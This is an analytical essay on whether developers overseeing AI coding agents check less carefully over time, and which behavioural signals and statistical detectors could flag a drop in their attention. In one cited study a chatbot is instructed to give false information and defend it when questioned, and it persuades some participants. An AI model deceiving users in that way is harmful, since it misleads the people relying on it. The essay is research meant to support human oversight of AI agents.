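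To find out whether reviewers had become more lenient in general, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7 percent of the agents' changes and 37.8 percent of human changes. By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1 percent, about ten points below approval of the agents' code. The gap was wider in July, but that month had only 207 reviews of human code.

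Improving agents could explain this pattern, though general leniency can't. If the agents wrote better code in June than in January, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of it and treat human code as before. Approval of human code might even have fallen because developers gave their routine changes to agents, so the changes they still wrote themselves were harder on average.

Yu and colleagues also looked at people who had reviewed the work of several agents. In this group, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin (between 8.7 and 9.8 points), which makes it less likely that one product's improvement caused the rise. Approval fell by ten points for Cursor, but that figure is based on only ten reviewer-agent pairs. Updates could still have improved all the products at once. In the full sample, the rise is clear only for Copilot, at 9.1 points, and the confidence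 intervals for the other three agents include no change.

Yu and colleagues' separate regressions for 343 reviewers can't easily distinguish the effect of experience from that of the date, for the reason given earlier. Comparing people who started at different times would help more. If one person writes her twentieth review in March and another writes his in June, they have the same experience but may face different versions of the agent. Yu and colleagues also compare the coefficients for reviews and days without saying whether the two are on a common scale. A more informative result is that experience predicted more approval for 65 percent of the reviewers, while a later date predicted it for 46 percent.

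Habituation is still plausible. The study shows that people who kept reviewing AI-written code approved a larger share of it over time, an increase greater than chance would produce, and that they wrote less feedback. It didn't measure code quality, so it can't show whether they let more faults through. Independently checking a sample of early and late code changes for defects would have been more useful here than any further analysis of approval rates.

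### Experienced users of a coding agent

Anthropic's usage study of February 2026 covers far more people but follows their reviewing less closely. The company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including in its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 or more use it in more than 40 percent.

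Commentators interpret the interruptions differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, and says this suggests a better sense of when oversight is needed. The Decoder says that they "don't intervene much more often". Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent of turns, but even experienced users leave about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

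Anthropic describes the move to automatic approval as gradual and infers that trust accumulates steadily, but a smooth average does not establish this for individuals. Suppose that each user approves every action by hand at first, then one day switches permanently to automatic approval. If some users switch in their thirtieth session and others in their four-hundredth, the average will rise gradually even though nobody changed gradually. A drift monitor would then have to find an abrupt switch in each person's record, which is much easier than finding a slow decline.

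Anthropic gives another explanation in the text reposted by The Greek Courier. Claude Code asks for manual approval by default, so some users may have wanted the agent to have more independence from the start and only later learned how to configure it. Selection may also explain part of the difference between new and experienced users, because people who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using the product long before reaching 750 sessions.

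The study also found that the agent's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. These stretches are at the 99.9th percentile, and the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The Decoder attributes the growth to several causes, including users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. A developer whose agent now works for 45 minutes at a time has fewer natural points at which to check it, whether or not her attention has changed.

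Comparing approval rates from different dates can also mislead. The approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier was 97 percent, while an older figure for the same product was 93 percent. Both the group of users and the models whose actions they were approving changed over time, so the increase does not show that users became less careful.

### What developers say about their own checking

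Usage data don't record developers' reasons for what they do, but researchers have also asked developers directly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about the requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "after that, I stopped caring".

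Habituation would feel like this to the person experiencing it. Other answers suggest more deliberate choices. Of the respondents, 31.8 percent said they oversee an agent less closely once it has performed reliably, and 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. The second group, at least, still distinguishes between requests. If the developer in the example belonged to it, she would still check request 112 properly, however far her overall verification rate had fallen.

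Work pressure also affects how much people check, and it can change within a day. One interviewee, with three hours to deliver software, said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. This might look like fatigue in a session log, because checking drops as the deadline approaches, but a break would add to the pressure. The drop would also start and end with the deadline, unlike a habit formed over months.

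Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6 percent is an underestimate because it is self-reported. That is plausible, since few people like to admit carelessness and some may not have noticed that they changed. But participants volunteered for a study about permissions, partly through online forums, and people with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to take part. A single survey also can't establish how much anyone changed, because it relies on people remembering how careful they used to be, and 70.1 percent of the same respondents said they pay close attention to permissions now.

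Some people become more careful. One interviewee grew more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents, a change that reflects what was being reported at the time more than his own experience. News of a serious accident could make thousands of operators check more on the same afternoon. A monitor designed to detect only declines would miss a sudden increase in checking, which may be evidence for an employer that the earlier level was too low.

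### A survey in which people delegated less

Survey research on generative AI also shows a decline in reliance over months. WRKdefined, a podcast network, carries a summary of an article that draws on a study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, surveyed six times over ten months. They became less willing to hand tasks to AI systems and to share information with them. The decline was largest for personally meaningful activities, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed relatively stable. The article's interpretation is that the pattern reflects calibration rather than simple habituation.

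This contradicts the idea that familiarity always increases reliance, but it is only weak evidence about checking, because people decide whether to delegate a task before there is any output to check. Someone who stops asking an AI to write birthday messages may still accept its business letters unread. She may even check less on average if she used to check the birthday messages most carefully. Likewise, if the developer did all her database work herself, sent the agent only simple edits and approved nearly all of them, her verification rate could fall even though she was using AI more cautiously.

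The survey also does not separate the effects of experience from those of calendar time. By the last wave, ten months after the first, participants may have used AI more, but they had also all lived through the same product releases and news. Including new users at each wave would have helped to separate these effects. If people who had just started using AI in the tenth month were as reluctant to delegate as the original participants, the change probably came from events in those ten months rather than from what participants had learned through use.

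## What an interface can record, and what the records show about checking

When GitHub reviewers approved more and commented less, they may have stopped looking closely, or the code may have improved. A session monitor's records are more detailed but ambiguous in the same way. An interface can log when an output appeared, what the operator opened, typed, copied or ran, and when she answered, but not whether she thought about the output or how far she trusts the agent. To measure trust itself, researchers use questionnaires or physiological readings, as Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*.

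The second premise in the case for monitoring is that these records change when the operator's checking changes. Mitchell and colleagues group the warning signs described earlier into three "signatures": time-based (review time), override (disagreement with the agent) and evidence-seeking (requests for more information). They test none of these in their position paper. They cite earlier research for the first two and label the third as their own proposal.

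To test such a signal, researchers need a separate measure of how well people checked. In most of the experiments below, they put errors into the AI's output and counted how many each person missed. These experiments mainly compare careful people with careless ones, whereas a drift monitor compares the same person at different times. A signal can work for one of these comparisons and fail for the other.

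### Acceptance and override rates

The override rate, the counterpart of the acceptance rate, is the share of outputs that the operator rejects or replaces. The acceptance rate would rise if the operator became more acquiescent, but also if the agent improved or the requests became easier.

In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students on a programming course an hour to solve a problem in Java with Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Clover occasionally suggested a line that was wrong for the student's purpose, such as one that counts down where the program should count up. Students failed this "attention check" if they accepted the line and didn't immediately change it. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail a larger share of the attention checks (a correlation of 0.73).

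That correlation is high partly because a student who accepts more suggestions overall will tend to accept more wrong ones. A student who accepted half of all suggestions at random would fail about half the checks, and one who accepted a tenth at random would fail about a tenth. Their acceptance rates would predict their failure rates even though neither student had read the suggestions. A better measure of attention would be how much less often a student accepts wrong lines than good ones.

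For override signatures, Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of medical alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York responded to alerts over three and a half years. The records covered about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

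Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information to sort the useful from the useless. The other was desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it, much like habituation. The results for reminders fitted overload better:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder.
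- For each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient, they were 10 percent less likely to accept.
- The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference.
- Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and later in the season more patients had probably already had the vaccine elsewhere.

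Clinicians accepted fewer than one percent of the drug warnings, so there was little room for that rate to fall further.

This is weak support for using override rates to detect tiredness. The workload figures were annual totals, so they can't show whether a clinician answered differently at the end of a long shift. The analysis of overload also compared clinicians' averages, not the same clinician when fresh and when tired. The evidence doesn't rule out desensitisation either, since six reminders are few. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

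The effect is also the opposite of what Mitchell and colleagues propose to look for. Overloaded clinicians override the machine more often, whereas the operator of an AI agent is supposed to override the agent less as her attention fades. Both would make sense if people fall back on whichever answer takes the least effort. A clinician dismisses a reminder so that the visit can continue, and the developer in the running example approves a request so that she can get back to her code. A monitor should therefore track how often the operator gives the easiest answer, which in some interfaces will be a rejection.

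An override may also be correct, and Ancker and colleagues could not judge which overrides were appropriate. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Most of the reminders in the New York study also appeared when a chart was opened, so bad timing may explain some of its overrides.

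### Review time

Review time, or dwell time, is the time from when an output appears to when the operator first responds to it. A short review time suggests a superficial look. But outputs differ in length, and dividing review time by length creates a new error.

Suppose the developer needs five seconds to orient herself and then half a second for each line. She would spend 10 seconds on a ten-line change, or one second per line, and 55 seconds on a 100-line change, or 0.55 seconds per line. If the agent's changes grew from ten lines to 100 during the morning, her time per line would fall by almost half even though she read just as carefully. It would be better to use the baseline period to estimate how her review time depends on length, and then compare each later review with the time expected for an output of that length.

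A very short review can rule out careful reading, but only for long outputs. Someone who reads four words a second can't read a 300-word explanation in three seconds. But request 112 is a single command, which they could read in that time. A long review is even weaker evidence of how carefully someone read, because the developer may have been away from the screen.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Easier text would also shorten review time, so a monitor has to record properties of the output as well as the reader's response.

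In the Clover experiment, students with longer average dwell times tended to fail fewer attention checks, but the correlation was only −0.26, just short of conventional statistical significance for 55 people. Hutchison and colleagues say in their discussion that longer dwell times went with slightly better programming performance, but the correlation they report, −0.17, is in the opposite direction. They also note that an experienced programmer may reject a bad line at a glance, while a novice may stare at it without understanding it.

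*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in time from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect, meaning an error that the checks did not expose. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

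People probably spent some of that extra time after finding a defect, because they then had to correct the code and test it again. A live monitor could use only the time before they found it. This problem was worse in the GitHub records, where review time included the time a change spent waiting in a queue.

Participants who caught the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62 percent compared with 43 percent. They may have been reading and thinking, though some may have been waiting for the agent. Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. A monitor that used time spent typing as a sign of engagement would therefore have missed the more attentive participants.

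### Opened files and test runs

The verification rate counts checks, so it seems to be the most direct signal, but it can be too high or too low. The developer could open a file only to copy from it, or run a test in another program that the monitor can't observe.

A more serious objection is that people can check a lot without evaluating anything that matters. Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks. Of these 71, participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 (92 percent) but fixed the defect in only 28 (39 percent).

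One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge, even though the requirements included cancellations. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. A log that only counted test runs would record all three tests the same way.

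Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking failed. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a risk that arose from the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and fixed it in 26. They made the other two fixes in other ways, at least one by reading and editing the code directly.

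The comparison between the two halves of the experiment is even stronger evidence against using a simple verification rate. Participants completed three tasks, saw how their solutions had done, and then completed three more.

| Silent-defect tasks | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Participant made an extra check | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Check addressed a risk in the requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
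| Participant recognised the defect by this route | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Participant fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

People caught nearly twice as many defects while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed the same. A monitor based on that share would have missed the improvement, whatever its cause, and could miss a similar decline. The feedback, practice and the particular tasks may all have contributed to the improvement.

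Checking may also change too quickly for a monitor that averages over half an hour. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study. If it does, a single success can be enough to undo the caution that a failure produced.

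Test runs were no better as a signal in the Clover experiment, where students who ran their code more often also failed more attention checks. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted lines quickly and relied on running the program to find out whether the lines worked. Running the program is also a form of checking, but it happens later and is less specific.

A monitor could try to record what a check could have revealed, for example whether a test used new inputs or covered the changed lines. This is harder to automate. Dissanayake and colleagues classified participants' messages and test code by hand, and two of the researchers agreed on 75 percent of a sample.

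### Edits after acceptance

An operator who changes an output after accepting it has presumably read at least part of it. The simplest measure is the share of accepted outputs that she edits within a set time. On average, the students who used Clover accepted about a quarter of the suggestions unchanged, accepted another quarter but immediately edited or deleted them, and ignored the rest. Counting only presses of the Tab key would have given roughly twice the acceptance rate that Hutchison and colleagues recorded.

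For longer texts, a monitor can measure how much of the AI's wording remains in the final version. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured this in 47 people who wrote about a short story, with or without an AI suggestion on the screen. They also compared the unaided answers with the AI's text, a useful precaution because any two texts about the same story will share some words. Participants who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts more similar to it.

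However, Welzel and Vincent had checked the suggestions for accuracy and included no errors, so keeping the AI's wording was not a mistake. Their measure shows how much people adopted, not whether they over-relied. A careful reader might leave a correct answer unchanged, while a careless one might change a few words to make it sound more personal. Edits can also come hours later, when the operator notices a problem she missed at first.

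### Patterns of copying, scrolling and switching

Researchers can search the whole log for sequences associated with missed errors, rather than choosing one signal in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, with 77 participants and a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers gave the chatbot false information for three tasks and instructed it to defend the errors if a participant questioned them. Participants had 15 minutes for each trial.

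- **Quiz.** Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, in separate trials with and without the chatbot, which recommended a plausible but wrong order. The overreliance score was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it, scaled to the range across participants.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts. The score was the share of these that remained in the final summary.
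- **Trip planning.** Participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the researchers had prepared 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. The score was the share that ended up in the itinerary.

A browser extension logged mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deletions, highlighting, copying, pasting, tab switches, and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. They described each event with 37 numbers covering its type, its time within the session, the page where it happened, and details such as the length of pasted text.

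They then trained a separate autoencoder for each task and window length. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a short code and approximately reconstructs the original from it. Windows with similar sequences of events receive similar codes, so a clustering algorithm can group them without using anyone's overreliance score. Liu and colleagues found 154 clusters in total.

Liu and colleagues kept a cluster only if its overreliance scores did not differ significantly between the data used to form it and separate test data, and if the average score in the first set predicted the average in the second. This left 54 clusters. Overreliance was notably high or low in 18 of them, and the other 36 showed no significant difference. They then examined typical sequences, compared them with what participants said about their strategies, and identified five patterns.

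| Behaviour | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip planning | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits afterwards |
| Reading the task first | Summary, trip planning | Pattern absent | Scrolling and pausing on the task page at the start |
| Going back to the chatbot | Quiz | A switch to the chatbot for each item ranked | One look at the chatbot's answer, then independent ranking |
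| Finding and editing text | Summary | Fast scrolling, then a long copy or paste | Clicking on specific places, typing and deleting |
| Hesitating before a question | Quiz | A long pause, then writing and rewriting a message to the chatbot | Pattern absent |

These patterns are plausible, but they aren't enough to detect drift. Each person has one overreliance score per task, and the analysis assigns it to every window in that task. If someone pasted carelessly for five minutes and then checked everything for ten, all those windows would have the same score. The analysis therefore can't show when that person was over-relying on the AI, which a drift monitor must detect. It includes the time of each event but doesn't compare people's behaviour with their own earlier behaviour.

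The number of windows also overstates the amount of data. A 15-minute task yields 841 one-minute windows, but neighbouring windows share 59 seconds and all come from one person. The hesitation pattern is based on nine participants. For some other patterns, the paper's text and summary table give different numbers, such as 36 and 32 participants for copying and pasting. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, though they hope others can adapt the method for live detection.

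Like acceptance in the Clover experiment, copying and pasting has a built-in link to its outcome. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs into an itinerary brings in more details, including false ones. She may also paste first and check later, or paste quickly because she has only 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit could have caused some of the behaviour they associate with overreliance.

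Participants read the task mostly within the first half-minute, when it was new to them. A monitor that used the opening minutes of a session as its baseline would therefore register a drop in reading in nearly every session, including those of careful operators. To avoid this, it would have to compare the start of one task with the start of the next.

### Follow-up questions

An interface can count the questions an operator asks about each output. To measure Mitchell and colleagues' evidence-seeking signature, it would also have to classify requests by their stakes. The measure could then be the percentage of consequential requests that prompt a question minus the percentage of trivial ones that do. If the developer asked about 50% of deletions and 10% of typo corrections at nine, but only 10% of both at noon, the difference would fall from 40 percentage points to zero.

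Liu and colleagues' hesitation pattern shows why not every question should be counted as a check. Some participants in the quiz sensibly challenged the chatbot, for example by pointing out that there is no air on the moon, but they were putting their doubts to the same chatbot that had made the mistake. One participant explained why they disagreed and reported that "it convinced me". In a log, the question and long exchange could look like careful checking, even though the participant ended up accepting the error.

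Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment. One interviewee said that even long exchanges could be mindless when they consisted mostly of replies such as "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another wrote long prompts when thinking and short ones when not. But a short prompt may also come from someone who knows what she wants, and a user may ask fewer questions because the agent's explanations have improved.

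Where the operator looks for evidence may therefore be more informative than how often she looks. Opening the documentation or running an independent test can produce evidence that the agent did not supply. Neither study tested whether a drop in such checks over a session predicts missed errors.

### Gaze and other bodily signals

Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at an output, which no click log can. Common measures are the number of fixations per minute (moments when the eyes rest on one point) and the number and size of saccades (the jumps between them). A tracker can also record how long someone looked at a particular part of the screen. If the developer never looked at the folder's name in request 112, she can't have read it, but even if she did look, she may not have been paying attention.

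In the autopilot study by Ficarella and colleagues, people's eyes moved around the display less before they responded slowly. The evidence from work with a coding agent is less encouraging. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants made about 147 fixations per minute when they fixed the defect and 167 when they did not. However, the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute in the task where they succeeded.

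A monitor that learned from the first comparison to treat fewer fixations as better checking would misjudge these people. Personal baselines are meant to avoid this kind of error, but after Dissanayake and colleagues accounted for task duration and task order, they could not tell whether a person's higher fixation rate went with more success or less. These measures also describe eye movement in general, and whether someone looked at the faulty line might predict success better.

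Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not distinguish successful from unsuccessful checking. Physiological arousal fell gradually during the session, so a monitor that relied on it could have reported a steady decline while people were catching more defects.

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 tasks where they had missed the defect, so confidence did not help identify misses. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect. This is some support for comparing operators with themselves. But participants gave the rating after the task, and finding an error may have convinced them that they had been thorough.

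### Comparing the signals

The last column of the table is about whether a signal is associated with catching more or fewer errors. None of these studies tested whether a change from an operator's own behaviour at the start of a session predicts that she will miss more errors.

| Signal | Possible meaning | What else could produce it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher acceptance rate | Growing acquiescence | A better agent, easier requests | Strong correlation with missed errors in Hutchison and colleagues, but partly built in |
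| Change in override rate | Fatigue or overload | Repeated, irrelevant or badly timed prompts | Weak for fatigue: Ancker and colleagues found links with the number and repetition of reminders, not with annual workload |
| Shorter review time for a given length | Superficial reading | Expertise, familiar content, clearer output | Moderate in Dissanayake and colleagues, though fixing errors also takes time; weak in Hutchison and colleagues |
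| Fewer opened files or test runs | Less checking | Checks elsewhere, a switch to later review | Weak as a simple count: defect detection nearly doubled in Dissanayake and colleagues while the share of tasks with an extra check stayed flat |
| Fewer edits after acceptance | Uncritical adoption | Output that needs no changes | Weak: Welzel and Vincent measured adoption of error-free text |
| More copying and pasting of long passages | Use without review | Time pressure, checking after pasting | Suggestive in Liu and colleagues, but for whole tasks and partly built in |
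| Fewer follow-up questions | Less interest in evidence | Clearer explanations, better first prompts | Untested as a sign of decline; in Liu and colleagues, some people asked questions and still accepted the error |
| Change in eye movements | Less attention to the output | Different task or layout, individual habits | Inconsistent: the direction reversed within individuals in Dissanayake and colleagues |

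## Statistical methods for detecting a change

Even if one of these signals tracks how carefully an operator checks, a monitor still has to distinguish a lasting change from chance variation. An operator who has a 60 percent chance of checking each output, independent of the others, will leave the next five unchecked about one time in a hundred without any change in her habits.

Statisticians have worked on detecting changes since at least the 1950s, mostly for factories and later for hospitals and software. In machine learning, as *TRACE* (2026) points out, the usual methods track one model's error rate by comparing its answers with known correct ones. A session monitor can't do that because nobody knows during the session which errors the operator has missed. It has to apply the same mathematics to her behaviour instead.

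Two averages measure how well a detector performs: the number of outputs between false alarms when behaviour hasn't changed, and the delay between a real change and the signal. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) calls them the in-control and out-of-control average run lengths. Raising a detector's threshold lengthens both, so improving one worsens the other unless analysts add data or choose a better method.

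A second operator checks 18 of her first 30 outputs, or 60 percent. Her employer wants to know if her verification rate falls to 35 percent.

### Five detectors

The simplest detector averages the most recent outputs and compares the result with a fixed limit. Let *xₜ* be 1 if she checks output *t* and 0 if she doesn't. With a window of *w* outputs, the moving average is

*Mₜ* = (*xₜ₋w₊₁* + … + *xₜ*) / *w*

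and the monitor signals when *Mₜ* falls below the limit. Suppose the window holds 20 outputs and the limit is 40 percent, so that seven or fewer checks raise a signal. An operator who still checks 60 percent will produce such a window about 2 percent of the time, and she starts a new window with every output. After a real fall, the window still contains old outputs for a while, which delays the signal. A shorter window reacts faster but fluctuates more.

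The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no window. It adds up evidence for a change and starts again from zero whenever the evidence runs out:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *Wₜ*)

Here *Wₜ* is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest observation's probability after the change to its probability before the change. An unchecked output has a probability of 0.65 after the fall in checking and 0.40 before it, so it adds ln(0.65/0.40), about 0.49. A checked output adds ln(0.35/0.60), about −0.54. The monitor signals a change when *S* reaches a threshold, here 3.

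If the operator leaves one output unchecked, the sum rises from zero to 0.49. Checking the next output would lower it to −0.05, so the test resets it to zero. Three unchecked outputs then raise it to 1.46, and one check lowers it to 0.92. Starting from zero, six unchecked outputs in a row raise the sum to 2.91, just short of a signal, and a seventh raises it to 3.40.

Without the reset, two hours of careful checking would push her sum far below zero, and a later lapse would go unnoticed until the sum had climbed back up. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, show this weakness in a chart that some surgeons use to plot the running difference between expected and actual deaths. They simulated surgeons whose patients died at the expected rate of 10 percent, except for six deaths in a row just before the hundredth patient. At the hundredth patient, every CUSUM was above its limit, compared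 with 32 percent of the running-difference charts.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes another common form of the CUSUM, which adds each observation's excess over the baseline mean, minus an allowance *k*. For yes-or-no data, the two forms differ only in scale. In our example, *k* is about 0.13, so the sum rises on average only if the operator checks fewer than about 47 percent of outputs. After a lasting fall from 60 to 50 percent, the sum would still drift back towards zero, and the monitor would catch the fall only through chance fluctuations.

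The Page-Hinkley test is a close relative. Let *uᵢ* be 1 for an unchecked output and 0 for a checked one, and let *ūᵢ* be the average of all values up to that point. The test computes

*mₜ* = the sum of (*uᵢ* − *ūᵢ* − *d*) for all outputs so far

where *d* is a small tolerance, and signals when *mₜ* has risen more than a threshold *h* above its lowest value so far. If *ūᵢ* were a fixed baseline, this would be exactly the CUSUM with *d* as its allowance. Because it is a running average, the user doesn't need to supply a baseline, but the reference moves with the operator. If she checks 60 percent of 30 outputs and then 35 percent of 30 more, the average verification rate it compares her with has already fallen to 47.5 percent. A slow enough decline could carry the average down with it and never raise a signal. For session-start monitoring, a fixed baseline is the better choice.

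Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, keeps a window of past outputs that grows while behaviour looks stable. After each output, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with *n₀* outputs and a newer part with *n₁*. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4*n*/*a*) / (2*m*) ), with *n* = *n₀* + *n₁* and 1/*m* = 1/*n₀* + 1/*n₁*,

it signals and drops the older part. The constant *a* limits the probability of a false cut at each step. ADWIN doesn't need to know the size of the change in advance, and its limit on false cuts holds for any stable average.

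ADWIN needs a lot of data to give that guarantee. With *a* at 0.05 and 30 outputs in each part, ε is 0.53, so our operator's rate would have to fall from 60 percent to about 7 percent before ADWIN detected the change. To detect a fall to 35 percent, it would need roughly 160 outputs in each part. ADWIN is therefore much better suited to a service that handles thousands of requests an hour than to one person's working session. It also discards the start of the session after the first cut, so the monitor would have to save the baseline separately to compare later behaviour with it.

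Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, track the "run length", the number of observations since the last change. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them after each observation:

1. For each run length, it predicts the new observation from the data in that run alone.
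2. It multiplies the run's probability by how well the run predicted what happened.
3. It divides the result between two possibilities. Either the run continues and grows by one, or a change has occurred and the run length returns to zero. The hazard rate, the assumed chance of a change at each step, sets the proportions.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose the monitor treats the operator's first 30 outputs as a single run, uses a 1 percent chance of change at each output, and gives every verification rate equal probability after a change. The operator then leaves seven outputs in a row unchecked. These seven are about 31 times more probable if a new run began just before them than if the old one continued. But the prior probability of a change at any particular output was only 1 percent. Summed over all the places among the seven where a new run could have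 begun, the probability of a recent change is a little under 40 percent. The same seven outputs would have pushed the CUSUM over its threshold of 3, which suggests that 3 is a fairly low threshold for a rare change.

Adams and MacKay designed the method for abrupt changes and assumed that behaviour after a change is unrelated to behaviour before it. They tried it on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns, and the dates of coal-mining disasters, none of which involved people whose attention slowly fades. The method may split a gradual decline into several small changes or detect it late. It also reports improvements, so the monitor has to compare the estimated rates before and after a change to see which way behaviour moved.

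| Method | What it compares recent behaviour with | Sudden change | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average with a fixed limit | A preset limit | Delayed while old outputs remain in the window | Signals once the rate has fallen far enough |
| CUSUM | A fixed baseline | Fast, especially if the change has the size it was designed for | Good for small lasting falls, slower if the fall takes most of the session |
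| Page-Hinkley | The average so far | Good | Can miss it because the average follows the decline |
| ADWIN | The older part of its own window | Good with hundreds of outputs | Late, because the difference between the parts builds up slowly |
| Bayesian change-point detection | Every possible run since the last change | Designed for this | Poor fit, may split the decline into steps |

For a session with one or two hundred outputs and a baseline taken at the start, the CUSUM is the strongest candidate. It is still slower to detect a gradual decline. If our operator's checking rate falls evenly from 60 to 35 percent over 90 outputs, the sum tends not to rise until about halfway through.

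### How long the CUSUM takes, and how often it is wrong

We can work out the CUSUM's performance by following the probability of each possible value of the sum from one output to the next. If the operator's rate drops to 35 percent while the sum is at zero, the signal comes after 20 outputs on average. If her rate stays at 60 percent, a false alarm comes about every 220 outputs. Siegmund's approximation, a shortcut that treats the data as normally distributed, puts false alarms about 260 outputs apart, or about 130 without its correction for the size of the steps.

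A delay of 20 outputs can be too long, depending on when the change happens. If the developer in the running example had changed in this way at request 85, the signal would have come, on average, at about request 105, in time to protect her folder. If she had changed at request 100, the signal would have come at about request 120, after the folder was gone.

Even if false alarms come only once every 220 outputs on average, an operator who handles 90 more outputs after her baseline has roughly a three in ten chance of one that morning. Suppose real drift occurs on one morning in ten and the monitor always catches it. Over 100 mornings, it would raise 10 correct signals and about 28 false ones, so nearly three in four signals would be wrong. Operators would probably learn to dismiss the signals, as they may have learned to dismiss permission prompts.

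*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) recommends setting the threshold from the chance of a false alarm in a period of known length. The method is to simulate many periods without any change, record the highest value the CUSUM reaches in each, and choose a threshold that only a small share of these values exceed. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of mornings in our example, the employer would have to raise the threshold from 3 to about 4.7, which would make the average delay about 33 outputs. Over the same 100 mornings, the monitor would raise between four and five false signals, so most of its signals would be correct, provided that drift began early enough in the morning for the monitor to detect it.

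These figures assume that each decision to check an output is independent of the previous one. Real operators probably check in clusters, for example opening all the files for one feature and then approving a series of small edits. If our operator checked either both or neither of each pair of outputs, her overall rate could stay at 60 percent, but a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm about every 80 outputs. A monitor should therefore group related outputs, or set its threshold using real sessions in which checking stayed steady.

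### Thirty outputs are a weak baseline

The calculation also assumes that the operator's true rate is 60 percent, but all we know is that she checked 18 of 30. The usual 95 percent interval is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 30) = 0.60 ± 0.175

so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 78 percent.

If her true rate is 50 percent, she happened to check a few more outputs than usual at the start, and the monitor will treat her normal behaviour as a partial decline. False alarms will come about every 60 outputs instead of every 220, and the chance of at least one in the 90 outputs that follow is about four in five. If her true rate is 78 percent, the error goes the other way, and the monitor would classify a fall to 60 percent as normal.

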